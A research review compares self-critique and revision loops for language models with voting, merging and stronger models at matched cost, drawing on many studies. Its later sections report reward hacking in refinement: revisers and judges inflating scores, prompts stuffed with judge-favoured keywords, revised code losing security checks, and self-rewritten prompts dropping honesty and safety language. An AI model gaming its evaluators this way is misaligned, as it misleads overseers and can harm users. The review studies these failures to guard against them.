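The result depends on how researchers measure the budget. If they match output tokens, they compare the loop in the example with a vote over nine drafts. If they match the cost on Opus, the vote gets 14 drafts. If they match only the number of calls, it gets 21, even though a critique is much shorter than a draft.

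Waiting time can also affect which method is the better choice. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) compared two methods on AIME 2024 problems, each with a total budget of about 442,000 tokens. Revising one solution repeatedly scored 90.4, and writing several solutions in parallel, condensing them and refining the result scored 90.6. The longest sequence of steps in the second method used only 172,000 tokens, so it could finish much sooner.

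Using fewer tokens doesn't always save time. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, CoRefine used 95% fewer tokens than a vote over 20 answers but took 38% longer. The 20 answers could be generated in parallel, while each CoRefine attempt could start only after the previous one finished.

### Voting against self-criticism

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested seven methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. The methods were a single step-by-step answer, a single answer that starts with a plan, Self-Refine, two versions of Reflexion, best-of-N and debate. Mirzaei ran only four of them on the 7B model, so there were 36 comparisons in total.

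For each question, Mirzaei generated 16 independent answers and repeatedly drew smaller groups from them to measure the accuracy and average output tokens of votes of different sizes. On GSM8K, for example, Self-Refine with the 7B model used 1,374 output tokens per question, while a single sampled answer used 285. Since 1,374 tokens falls between a vote over four answers and a vote over six, Mirzaei estimated the vote's accuracy at that length from a straight line between the two.

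No method was reliably better than the vote in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten of them, the method was reliably worse after a correction for testing several methods on the same questions, and in two it was still reliably worse after a stricter correction across all 36. The table shows the results for Self-Refine, which ran for three rounds.

| Correct (%) | Single answer | Self-Refine | Vote at the same cost | Difference from the vote (95% interval) |
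|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 | −6.3 (−11.5 to −1.2) |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 | −6.3 (−11.8 to −0.8) |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 | −4.7 (−8.5 to −1.3) |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 | −5.1 (−10.5 to +0.1) |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 | −3.6 (−6.9 to −0.9) |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 | −6.3 (−11.1 to −2.0) |

The first two columns show that Self-Refine does even worse against a single answer than against voting. In five of the six rows, three rounds of criticism gave exactly the same accuracy as a single answer, at about five or six times the cost. Either the models rarely changed their answers, or the corrections and new mistakes cancelled out.

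Reflexion retries only when the model marks its own answer wrong. The 1.5B model marked its answers right on all 300 questions, so it never retried. Its scores looked respectable and its cost was low because the method had become a single answer with a short check. The 3B model accepted its first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions but only 31% of those in MATH-500. When Mirzaei forced the models to reflect and retry three times, they scored 4 to 10 points below the vote. Developers who test a loop that can stop itself should therefore record how often it revises an answer.

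Best-of-N allowed a cleaner test of the models' judgement. Each model wrote eight answers and picked the best, and Mirzaei compared its pick with the most common answer among the eight. For the two smaller models, the most common answer scored 5 to 17 points higher. For the 7B model, the gap was only 1 to 2 points, which could be due to chance. Its gap was smaller mostly because it usually picked the most common answer. On MATH-500, it picked a different answer on 24 questions. Among those where exactly one of the two answers was right, the model's pick was right only a third of the time.

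#### How far the result reaches

The results on MATH-500 partly reflect a limit of 1,024 tokens per call, which cut off some long solutions. This hurts a single answer more than a vote, which can still be correct when a few of its answers are cut off. On the 109 questions that every method finished with the 7B model, Self-Refine was 4.5 points behind the vote and no longer reliably worse, while best-of-N was 2.7 points ahead of it. These were also the easier questions, so neither this comparison nor the one on all questions is clearly the right one.

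Counting only output tokens favours the loop. When Mirzaei also counted input tokens for best-of-N, the method's deficit for the 1.5B model on GSM8K grew from 7.7 to 9.1 points. Self-Refine also feeds earlier output back into the model, so it would probably compare less well too if input tokens were counted.

A larger limitation is that every model criticised itself, and all were small and old by 2026 standards. The study included debate between copies of one model, but no critics from other developers. The results are good evidence against spending money on having a small model reconsider its own mathematics, but much weaker evidence against using a varied ensemble of strong critics.

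Two other papers report similar results for somewhat larger models. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that voting over parallel answers beat repeated attempts in sequence on AIME 2025, with models including Qwen3-14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 gained little from revising their own answers after the first pass. Having the two models exchange answers didn't produce lasting gains either, although they made different errors on about 30% of the questions.

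### Evidence in favour of refinement

#### Refining every sample before the vote

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The method generates eight solutions to a mathematics problem and refines each one four times. In each refinement, the same model continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it and corrects it. A majority vote then picks the final answer.

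The method beat a plain vote over eight answers for all four models, by an average of 4.5 to 12.5 points across five benchmarks. But it makes 104 model calls per question, compared with eight for the vote. Bilal and colleagues say their main comparison equalises the number of initial samples but not the computation.

They also report the gain in accuracy per 1,000 extra teraFLOPs, where a teraFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations. This number is positive whenever the method that uses more compute scores higher, so it doesn't show how accurate a vote could have been with the same compute. As a rough check, the last two columns below use their figures to compare the gain from replacing one answer with a vote and the gain from adding refinement to the vote.

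| | Vote over eight (%) | With refinement (%) | Points per 1,000 teraFLOPs, adding the vote | Points per 1,000 teraFLOPs, adding refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0 | 44.6 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2 | 25.7 | 7.3 | 17.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0 | 29.5 | 21.5 | 3.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 20.5 | 24.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |

For three of the four models, voting was the better use of the money. This doesn't settle the question, because the first few votes usually help most, and a vote over 100 answers might not be much better than one over eight. If eight answers take eight times as much computation as one, the refined version used about 6 to 34 times as much computation as the vote, so a fair comparison would need roughly 50 to 270 votes.

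Qwen2.5-1.5B is the exception. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 29.4% with voting to 58.0% with refinement. A version without the critique step still reached 55.6%, so most of the gain didn't come from criticism. The voting score also looks low, since Mirzaei's 1.5B model got 47.3% with one answer on a sample of the same problems, though the two studies may have used different versions of the model. Part of the gain may have come from the extra calls finishing or reformatting solutions from the first call.

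#### CoRefine

CoRefine reports using about 190 times fewer tokens than a vote over 512 answers. It leaves the language model unchanged but trains a small network, of about 211,000 parameters, that takes as input the model's confidence in each part of its solution. The network's output determines whether the system stops, rechecks the solution or tries a different approach.

Jin, Tanno and colleagues trained the network on solutions labelled with the help of the true answers. The solutions came from 30% of the problems in the same four competitions they used for testing. They set aside the other 70% for evaluation, but the results cover 30 problems per competition, which is the full set for AIME. Some training problems may therefore have counted towards the scores.

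The vote over 512 answers is also a poor baseline for measuring savings. With DeepSeek-8B on AIME 2024, it scored 85.3%, while a vote over 20 answers scored 90.6%. CoRefine used 32% to 95% fewer tokens than the 20-answer vote across 12 combinations of model and competition. CoRefine's score was higher in five, lower in five and the same in two, and the average difference was close to zero.

That is a real saving, but a smaller vote might have saved just as much. CoRefine used as many tokens as a vote over anywhere from 1 to 14 answers, and the main comparisons don't include votes of those sizes. CoRefine also doesn't use written criticism, so its results are better evidence for the value of deciding when to try again than for the value of critics.

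#### Newer models at matched cost

In *ODSA*, Meng and Zhang (2026) compared their system of the same name with several other methods on newer models, at roughly equal dollar cost. ODSA has one copy of a model direct other copies to write solutions, compare them and challenge the proposed answer. It cost 9 to 22 times as much as a single answer, and they set the number of samples or rounds in each of the other methods to match that cost.

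The tests used 50 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with three runs of each. In the table, "merging" means the model reads several independent solutions and writes a new one.

| Correct (%) | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE: single answer | 42.7 | 45.3 | 62.0 |
| HLE: Self-Refine, many rounds | 54.0 | 44.0 | 64.0 |
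| HLE: majority vote | 44.7 | 49.3 | 65.3 |
| HLE: best-of-N | 37.3 | 53.3 | 74.7 |
| HLE: merging | 60.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 |
| HLE: ODSA | 60.7 | 50.0 | 75.3 |
| Programming: single answer | 81.3 | 86.7 | 98.7 |
| Programming: Self-Refine, many rounds | 90.0 | 73.3 | 95.3 |
| Programming: best-of-N | 78.7 | 88.0 | 99.3 |
| Programming: merging | 90.0 | 90.0 | 98.7 |
| Programming: ODSA | 95.3 | 90.0 | 99.3 |

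Self-Refine beat the vote by 9.3 points with Gemma but lost by 5.3 with GPT-OSS and 1.3 with DeepSeek. On programming, it helped Gemma and made GPT-OSS much worse. Averaged over all six combinations of model and test, it gained only 0.7 points over a single answer. With 50 questions per test, a gap of a few points could be due to chance, but the effect varied between models by more than that.

Merging was a better use of the money. It beat Self-Refine in five of the six combinations and tied with it in the other, and it scored an average of 7.4 points higher than a single answer. Gemma's low HLE score with Best-of-N is partly due to a formatting failure, because the model often explained its choice in prose and the software took the first number in the text as its pick.

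The same model filled every role in all of these methods, so this still doesn't test an ensemble with different critics. It does show that Mirzaei's result for small models doesn't hold for all models. Whether self-criticism beats voting depends on the model, so a developer has to compare the two on the model they are using.

### When feedback comes from running the program

Revision compares better with extra sampling when the feedback contains new information. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tested both on HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks. It compared having a model revise its program using error messages, for up to five attempts, with having it write five independent programs. Across four models, revision used 11% to 54% fewer tokens and passed at least as many tests. Some of the saving may come from stopping after a success, and the two methods also used different temperatures.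 Still, an error message can point to a fault that another independent attempt might repeat.

### Paying for a better model instead

The money could also buy one answer from a stronger model. Yang, Li and colleagues tested this on 60 mathematics problems, counting the cost of every call each method made. "Revision" here means that the model critiques its own answer once and writes a new one if it finds a fault.

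| | Problems solved, out of 60 | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, one answer | 46 | 5.1¢ |
| Flash, revision | 48 | 9.6¢ |
| Flash, vote over three answers | 50 | 14.4¢ |
| Flash, picking the best of three answers | 52 | 17.6¢ |
| Opus, one answer | 57 | 10.3¢ |

Opus solved nine more problems than Flash with revision, at almost the same price per answer. Revision added two successes, but only one was a corrected answer, because in the other case the first attempt had returned nothing. Flash costs about half as much outside peak hours, which makes the cheaper methods more attractive but doesn't close the gap in accuracy.

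On 100 programming problems, Flash alone was the best choice. It solved 99 at 1.3 cents each, while one answer from Opus cost 2.8 cents. Revision lowered Flash's total to 98 because one critique ran out of tokens and the loop returned an empty answer. Keeping the first program as a fallback would have avoided the loss at no extra cost.

Criticism lowered performance more on tasks where a model acts in several apps. When Flash paused every two turns to review its own progress, it completed 55 of 160 tasks, down from 78. Actions in these tasks change the apps, so the model can't simply go back to an earlier draft.

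### What about essays and reports?

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with short answers, where a program can count votes. Mirzaei points out that on essays, self-criticism might well beat a weaker alternative, such as picking one draft at random. Essays also leave more room for improvement, because a reviser can fix a dull opening without harming the rest, whereas changing a correct number always makes it wrong.

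*Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, 2026) tested a form of voting that can be applied to prose. Three small models wrote up to 64 answers to each of 120 open-ended prompts. A program grouped answers with similar meanings and returned the most typical answer from the largest group. This improved quality by at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale, while the same method raised accuracy on mathematics by 10 to 29 points.

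The answers were too similar for a vote to make much difference. In a check with eight answers per prompt from Qwen2.5-3B, the largest group typically contained 97% of them. All 64 answers to "Should I buy a horse?" opened the same way and differed only in which factors they listed. A higher temperature made the answers more varied but lowered quality by 0.81 points, more than the vote could recover. Ahmed and Elafifi's results show that extra samples add little for small models, but they didn't test revision, so whether critics would add more remains unknown from this work.

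Someone with several drafts can still use them without a vote. *StoryAlign* (2026) has a trained scoring model choose the best of 16 stories, and checks its choices against human rankings. The merging method that did well in Meng and Zhang's tests doesn't need matching answers either, and a model could use it to combine the best parts of several reports. But those tests covered only questions with checkable answers, so its value for reports is uncertain.

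Evidence on revising longer answers is mixed. In *RefineBench*, which scores answers against a checklist, unguided self-refinement made all five Llama models worse over five turns, so stopping at the first draft would have cost less and scored higher. Llama 4 Maverick fell from 47.3 to 37.5, with most of the drop in the first revision.

Revision did better when a program could check the requirements. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Feature-Constrained Difficulty Control in Reading Comprehension Item Generation* (2026) describes a system that writes reading passages and answer options to exact specifications. Drawing more samples brought GPT-5 close to 90% on one measure of success. When the system instead revised five drafts in parallel until one met every requirement, all the models tested reached 100%. However, the two approaches don't appear to have had equal budgets, and checking such specifications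 is easier than judging whether an essay is persuasive.

For creative writing, a larger model may be a better use of the money. In *LLM Review* (2026), models criticise each other's stories without reading each other's revisions. A judging model's scores rose with the size of the writing model, while measures of novelty stayed fairly stable. Part of the increase may be bias, since the judge could give higher scores to writing from its own model family.

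None of these studies compares critics with extra drafts on the same budget for essays, reports or tone. The closest is the WritingBench experiment, where an off-the-shelf critic added only half a point over rewriting without one, and the critique cost extra. At the prices in the first table, the loop costs 26.3 cents on Opus, and the same model could write 11 drafts and merge them for 25.1 cents. A fair test could ask readers to compare the two results without knowing which method produced which, and include a single draft to check whether either method is worth paying for.

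## What goes wrong when a draft is revised many times?

Each round of revision tends to change a draft in ways the critics approve of. If the critics overrate ornate language, the reviser can add more of it every time, and the scores will rise even though readers like the text no better. Researchers call this reward hacking: raising a score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. It usually arises in training, where scores change a model's weights, but a feedback loop can also produce it by changing only the prompt.

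### Rising scores for essays that didn't improve

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, a judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggested improvements, which an author then used to rewrite the essay. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, played both roles.

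Pan and colleagues also paid 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays with the same rubric. Three of them scored each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same sequence of rewrites.

GPT-3.5 and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. GPT-3.5 then scored its own rewrites much higher than people did, and in the last round the human scores fell while the model's stayed high. Both sets of scores for grammar and punctuation kept rising. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or fell in the later ones. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and human scores were still rising towards the end, so stronger models may be less likely to overrate their rewrites. But the study tested only these two models, and both are now old.

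Seeing earlier rounds strongly affected the judge's scores. A second copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores were clearly inflated, and more so with three rounds than with one. When one saw more than the other, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

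These results support using a fresh critic, with no record of earlier rounds, to check the final draft. They are weaker evidence for using fresh critics inside the loop, because the second copy's scores never reached the author, and an author that follows a critic's advice can exploit that critic's errors too. Pan and colleagues also didn't test a judge built on a different model.

Later work found similar gaps, including the one between models and crop scientists over advice for rice growers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case with an obvious cause. A system was rewriting the standing prompt of a model that finds defects and explains its findings. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the new prompt made the model open every explanation with stock phrases full of those keywords. Wahi (2026) reports in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that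 the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the share of reported defects that were real didn't change.

Scoring errors are dangerous when they favour some drafts over others, because repeated revision can exploit them. A judge that adds one point to every draft still ranks the drafts correctly, as Wahi points out. That error is harmless unless the loop stops at a set score, in which case it could end the loop too early.

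### Critics that can't see the requirements

Feedback can also damage a draft when the critic lacks the information to judge it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested this on tasks with explicit constraints that a program could check. The table shows the share of constraints the answers met.

| | Constraints met |
|---|---|
| First answer | 84% |
| Revised with feedback from a judge that couldn't see the task | 70% |
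| Revised after a plain instruction to revise | 87% |
| Revised with a correct list of the broken constraints | 90% |

Each further round of feedback from the judge that couldn't see the task lowered the result again. Few developers would hide the whole task from a critic, but they could easily hide part of it. Many products keep their rules in a system prompt, and a critic may receive only the user's request and the answer. When Kumar and colleagues simulated this setup, the feedback lowered the results nearly as much. On a question-answering test, a judge that saw the question but not the source material also made the answers worse. On arithmetic, the loss could have been due to chance.

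The obvious remedy is to give every critic the rules and sources that the answer must follow. To test how much this helps critics find errors, Kumar and colleagues had three judges check claims with and without the source text. The source raised the judges' balanced accuracy from 57–59% to 78–80%, where guessing scores 50%. Paying 10 to 17 times as much for a better judge didn't make up for a missing source. In another test, judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as with the full text.

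### What averaging several critics can fix

Suppose draft A deserves 7 out of 10 and draft B deserves 6. Two of three critics score both drafts correctly, but the third overrates B by two points because B sounds confident. On its own, the third critic would choose B, by 8 to 7. The panel's average for B is only 6.7, so the panel chooses A. If all three critics overrate B by two points, its average is 8 and the panel chooses the worse draft. The critics agree in this second case, so a developer who watches for disagreement would get no warning.

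Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this mathematically. Suppose each critic's error on a draft is the sum of a part c that all critics share and a part u of its own. With J critics, the variance of the average error is

v = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Averaging the scores of more critics reduces the errors that differ between them but not the error they share. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no one can detect this shared error from the scores alone, because high scores from every critic could mean either that the draft is good or that they all overrate it. Telling which is true requires an outside check, such as a program that verifies the answer.

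The risk grows with the number of drafts. If a system writes K drafts and returns the one with the highest average score, that score will on average exceed the draft's true quality by at most

√(2v ln K)

This assumes that the critics have no constant bias and that very large errors are no more common than under a bell curve. For example, on a 100-point scale, the shared error might have a standard deviation of 3 points and each critic's own error a standard deviation of 4 points.

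| Critics | Standard deviation of the average error | Most overrating expected, 4 drafts | Most overrating expected, 16 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Unlimited | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.1 |

Four critics choosing among 16 drafts have about the same limit as one critic choosing among four, so adding drafts can cancel the benefit of adding critics. The formula also applies to drafts written in response to earlier scores, but only if the critics' errors remain as small and as unbiased on later drafts as on earlier ones. A reviser that gradually adds whatever the critics overrate breaks this condition, so a feedback loop could do worse than these figures.

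Afrin and Shihab also tested panels on 120 grade-school mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each from a very small model. A panel of five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and overrated its choices less. But it picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, while about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. Five alternatives to a plain average of the judges' scores, including using only the best judge, were not reliably better. The answers were independent samples, so the test doesn't show how a panel performs when a model revises its answers in response to the panel's comments.

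#### Does a held-out judge help?

A developer can look for gaming with a held-out judge, a model that scores the drafts but gives the reviser no feedback. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this while training a model. At regular intervals, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the same answers. If the training judge just gives higher scores in general, the gap between the two judges' scores stays constant. A growing gap suggests the model is learning to game the training judge. A developer could run the same test on a revision loop by scoring every draft with both judges.

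However, a held-out judge can make the same mistakes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a Gemma model was trained on its own verdicts about its mathematics answers. In one run, the share of answers it approved rose from 65% to 81%, while the share that were correct went from 24.2% to 23.4%. The share of wrong answers that a held-out Qwen judge accepted also rose, from 35% to 62%. Approval rose in three of the five runs and fell slightly in the other two.

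Qwen did much better when it solved each problem before seeing the proposed answer, accepting only about 0.5% of wrong answers. This method suits problems with one correct answer but would be hard to apply to an essay. All of this evidence comes from training, which can change a model much more than a few rounds of comments can.

### When the text settles

Many texts stop changing after a few rounds of revision. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* had GPT-5.5 revise 50 machine-learning abstracts ten times each, without critics, using the same instruction each time to improve the writing and preserve the content. At temperature zero, the first revision changed about 6% of the characters and the tenth about 0.03%. Every abstract eventually came back unchanged from a revision, after 2.6 rounds on average.

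At the default temperature, the average share of characters changed in round t closely followed the curve

Δₜ ≈ 0.0585e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The first term shrinks by about 60% with each round. The second stays at 0.7% because the model keeps changing punctuation and small phrases after it stops making larger changes.

A settled text can still contain errors that the reviser doesn't recognise. The evidence that these abstracts improved is also weak. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared three versions of ten abstracts and chose the last version each time. It also gave the last versions perfect scores for clarity, concision and style, but no human readers checked its judgments. A better test would be to have people compare the first and tenth revisions without knowing which was which.

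Revision may help less with whole papers. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), AI agents reviewed and revised their own research for up to three rounds at each stage. For two of the agents, revision raised the scores of ideas and experiments by about two to three points on average, but revising the written paper tended to leave its score unchanged or lower it.

### Losing breadth

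A revised answer can become more accurate but leave out more. Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, had models list the weaknesses of machine-learning papers. They compared each list with the weaknesses the papers' authors and reviewers had named, an average of 19 per paper. A judging model scored the lists and wrote feedback, which the models used to write new lists.

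| Llama 3 8B (%) | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Generated weaknesses that matched the reference list | 36.59 | 44.77 |
| Reference weaknesses that the model found | 66.45 | 53.83 |

Feedback raised precision (first row) by 8.18 points but lowered coverage (second row) by 12.62 points, a loss of two or three real weaknesses per paper. Al Azher and colleagues think the feedback led the model to polish its existing points instead of looking for new ones. A single combined score would hide this loss, because the F1 score calculated from these averages rises from about 47 to 49.

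GPT-4o mini's answers improved after one round of feedback but mostly got worse after a second. Four agents did different parts of the work, and the judge scored each on four qualities, such as depth and originality. Of the 16 scores, 15 rose after the first round and 12 fell after the second. The only agent that kept improving extracted weaknesses the authors had already admitted. The same model wrote the feedback and gave the scores, so repeated revision doesn't always raise even the critic's own ratings.

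One remedy, which Al Azher and colleagues didn't test, would be to compare the revised list with the first and restore any valid points that had disappeared. This would matter most for tasks such as safety reviews, where leaving out a real problem does more harm than including a doubtful one.

### Revised code can become less secure

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten pieces of code that had passed security checks. GPT-4o revised each one ten times under four kinds of instruction. Automatic tools and manual reviews found an average of 2.1 vulnerabilities per sample in the earliest rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10.

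Requests for new features produced the most vulnerabilities (158), and requests for better security produced the fewest (38). One efficiency request led the model to remove a check on memory limits in the first round. Some of the increase probably came from the code becoming more complex, not from revision itself. Shukla and colleagues also report 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but it is unclear what they compared this with, since the original code supposedly had none. They recommend human review between rounds and no more than three rounds without it, but they tested neither.

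*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with more models and compared several remedies. An automatic scanner found more flaws in the final code than in the original in 43.7% of GPT-4o's ten-revision sequences. For serious flaws alone, the rate was 10.5% for GPT-5 Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

Scanners look for known patterns, so they can miss the removal of a protection. When asked to simplify some code, one model deleted the function that checked users' input, and the scanner found nothing wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore also had Claude Opus 4.5 look for hidden security problems. The table shows how often GPT-5 Nano's code ended up worse than the original.

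| Protection | More serious flaws found by the scanner | More hidden security problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Self-Refine | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Reject changes that add flaws the scanner can find | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Reject changes that fail tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Both of these checks | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0.0% | 2.1% |

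Self-criticism made almost no difference. The scanner stopped the flaws it could detect but not the hidden ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the scanner made hidden problems more common by encouraging larger changes. But if each method had 96 sequences, as in their main tests, the rise in hidden problems from 12.5% to 20.8% could be due to chance.

SCAFFOLD-CEGIS identifies the parts of the code that protect it, such as input checks, and rejects any revision that removes one. It also runs the tests and the scanner, limits the size of each change, and returns to the previous version if repeated attempts fail. The fall to 2.1% is too large for chance to explain easily. However, the system completed only 77% of the requested changes, and some of its advantage may come from changing less. An essay loop could use a similar rule by listing the facts and qualifications that every revision must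 keep, though none of the studies above tested this.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Errors can build up further when the text being revised is a standing prompt, because each new version guides the next rewrite. In Stroganov's experiments, each model rewrote its own prompt, starting from an empty one. It tried new versions in conversations and decided which to adopt, usually with a limit of 20 versions per run.

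For runs where the task was to improve the prompt, Stroganov then checked whether the adopted changes had helped. In each comparison, the model answered a question under the old prompt and under the new one. The same model, working under the old prompt, chose the better answer without being told which prompt had produced each. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

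| Model | Runs that settled, out of 9 | Drafts rejected | New version better / worse / no clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 71.6% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68.2% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18.1% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 15.8% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 43.8% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 3.6% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

The models that kept revising differed in how much they changed the draft. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words, but typically about 30% of the distinct words in each version were new. Version 50 kept the eight sections of version 49 and replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded". Gemini replaced most of its wording each time as it invented new personas. Grok often added only a few words, such as "health literacy", and described the result as a genuine step forward.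 A rule that stops revision after a small change would therefore have ended many of Grok's runs but not GPT-4o's or Gemini's.

GPT-5.1's prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and the judge often preferred the shorter answers that the older versions produced. GPT-4o's results are harder to interpret because its verdict changed with the order of the answers in all 20 comparisons. The answers may have been equally good, or GPT-4o may have been a poor judge.

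The models' stated values were more stable than their wording. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first version, and no model adopted deception or seeking power as a value. But 22 of the 54 runs at some point dropped the language for at least one of four core values: honesty, helpfulness, safety and admitting uncertainty. The Claude models tended to lose it by shortening their prompts, and one Sonnet run ended with a prompt of only eight words. GPT-4o and Gemini lost it by replacing one set of terms with another. Stroganov didn't test whether the models' behaviour changed with their prompts.

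None of the 631 notes the models wrote on their improvements mentioned that a difference between two answers might be due to chance. A safer loop would have a different model compare several answers from the old and new prompts before each change is adopted. It should also include a run with no added prompt, since the models' first self-written prompts beat an empty one in only 9 of 16 comparisons. Stroganov used blind comparisons only after the runs had ended, so did not test whether using them during the runs would stop the drift.
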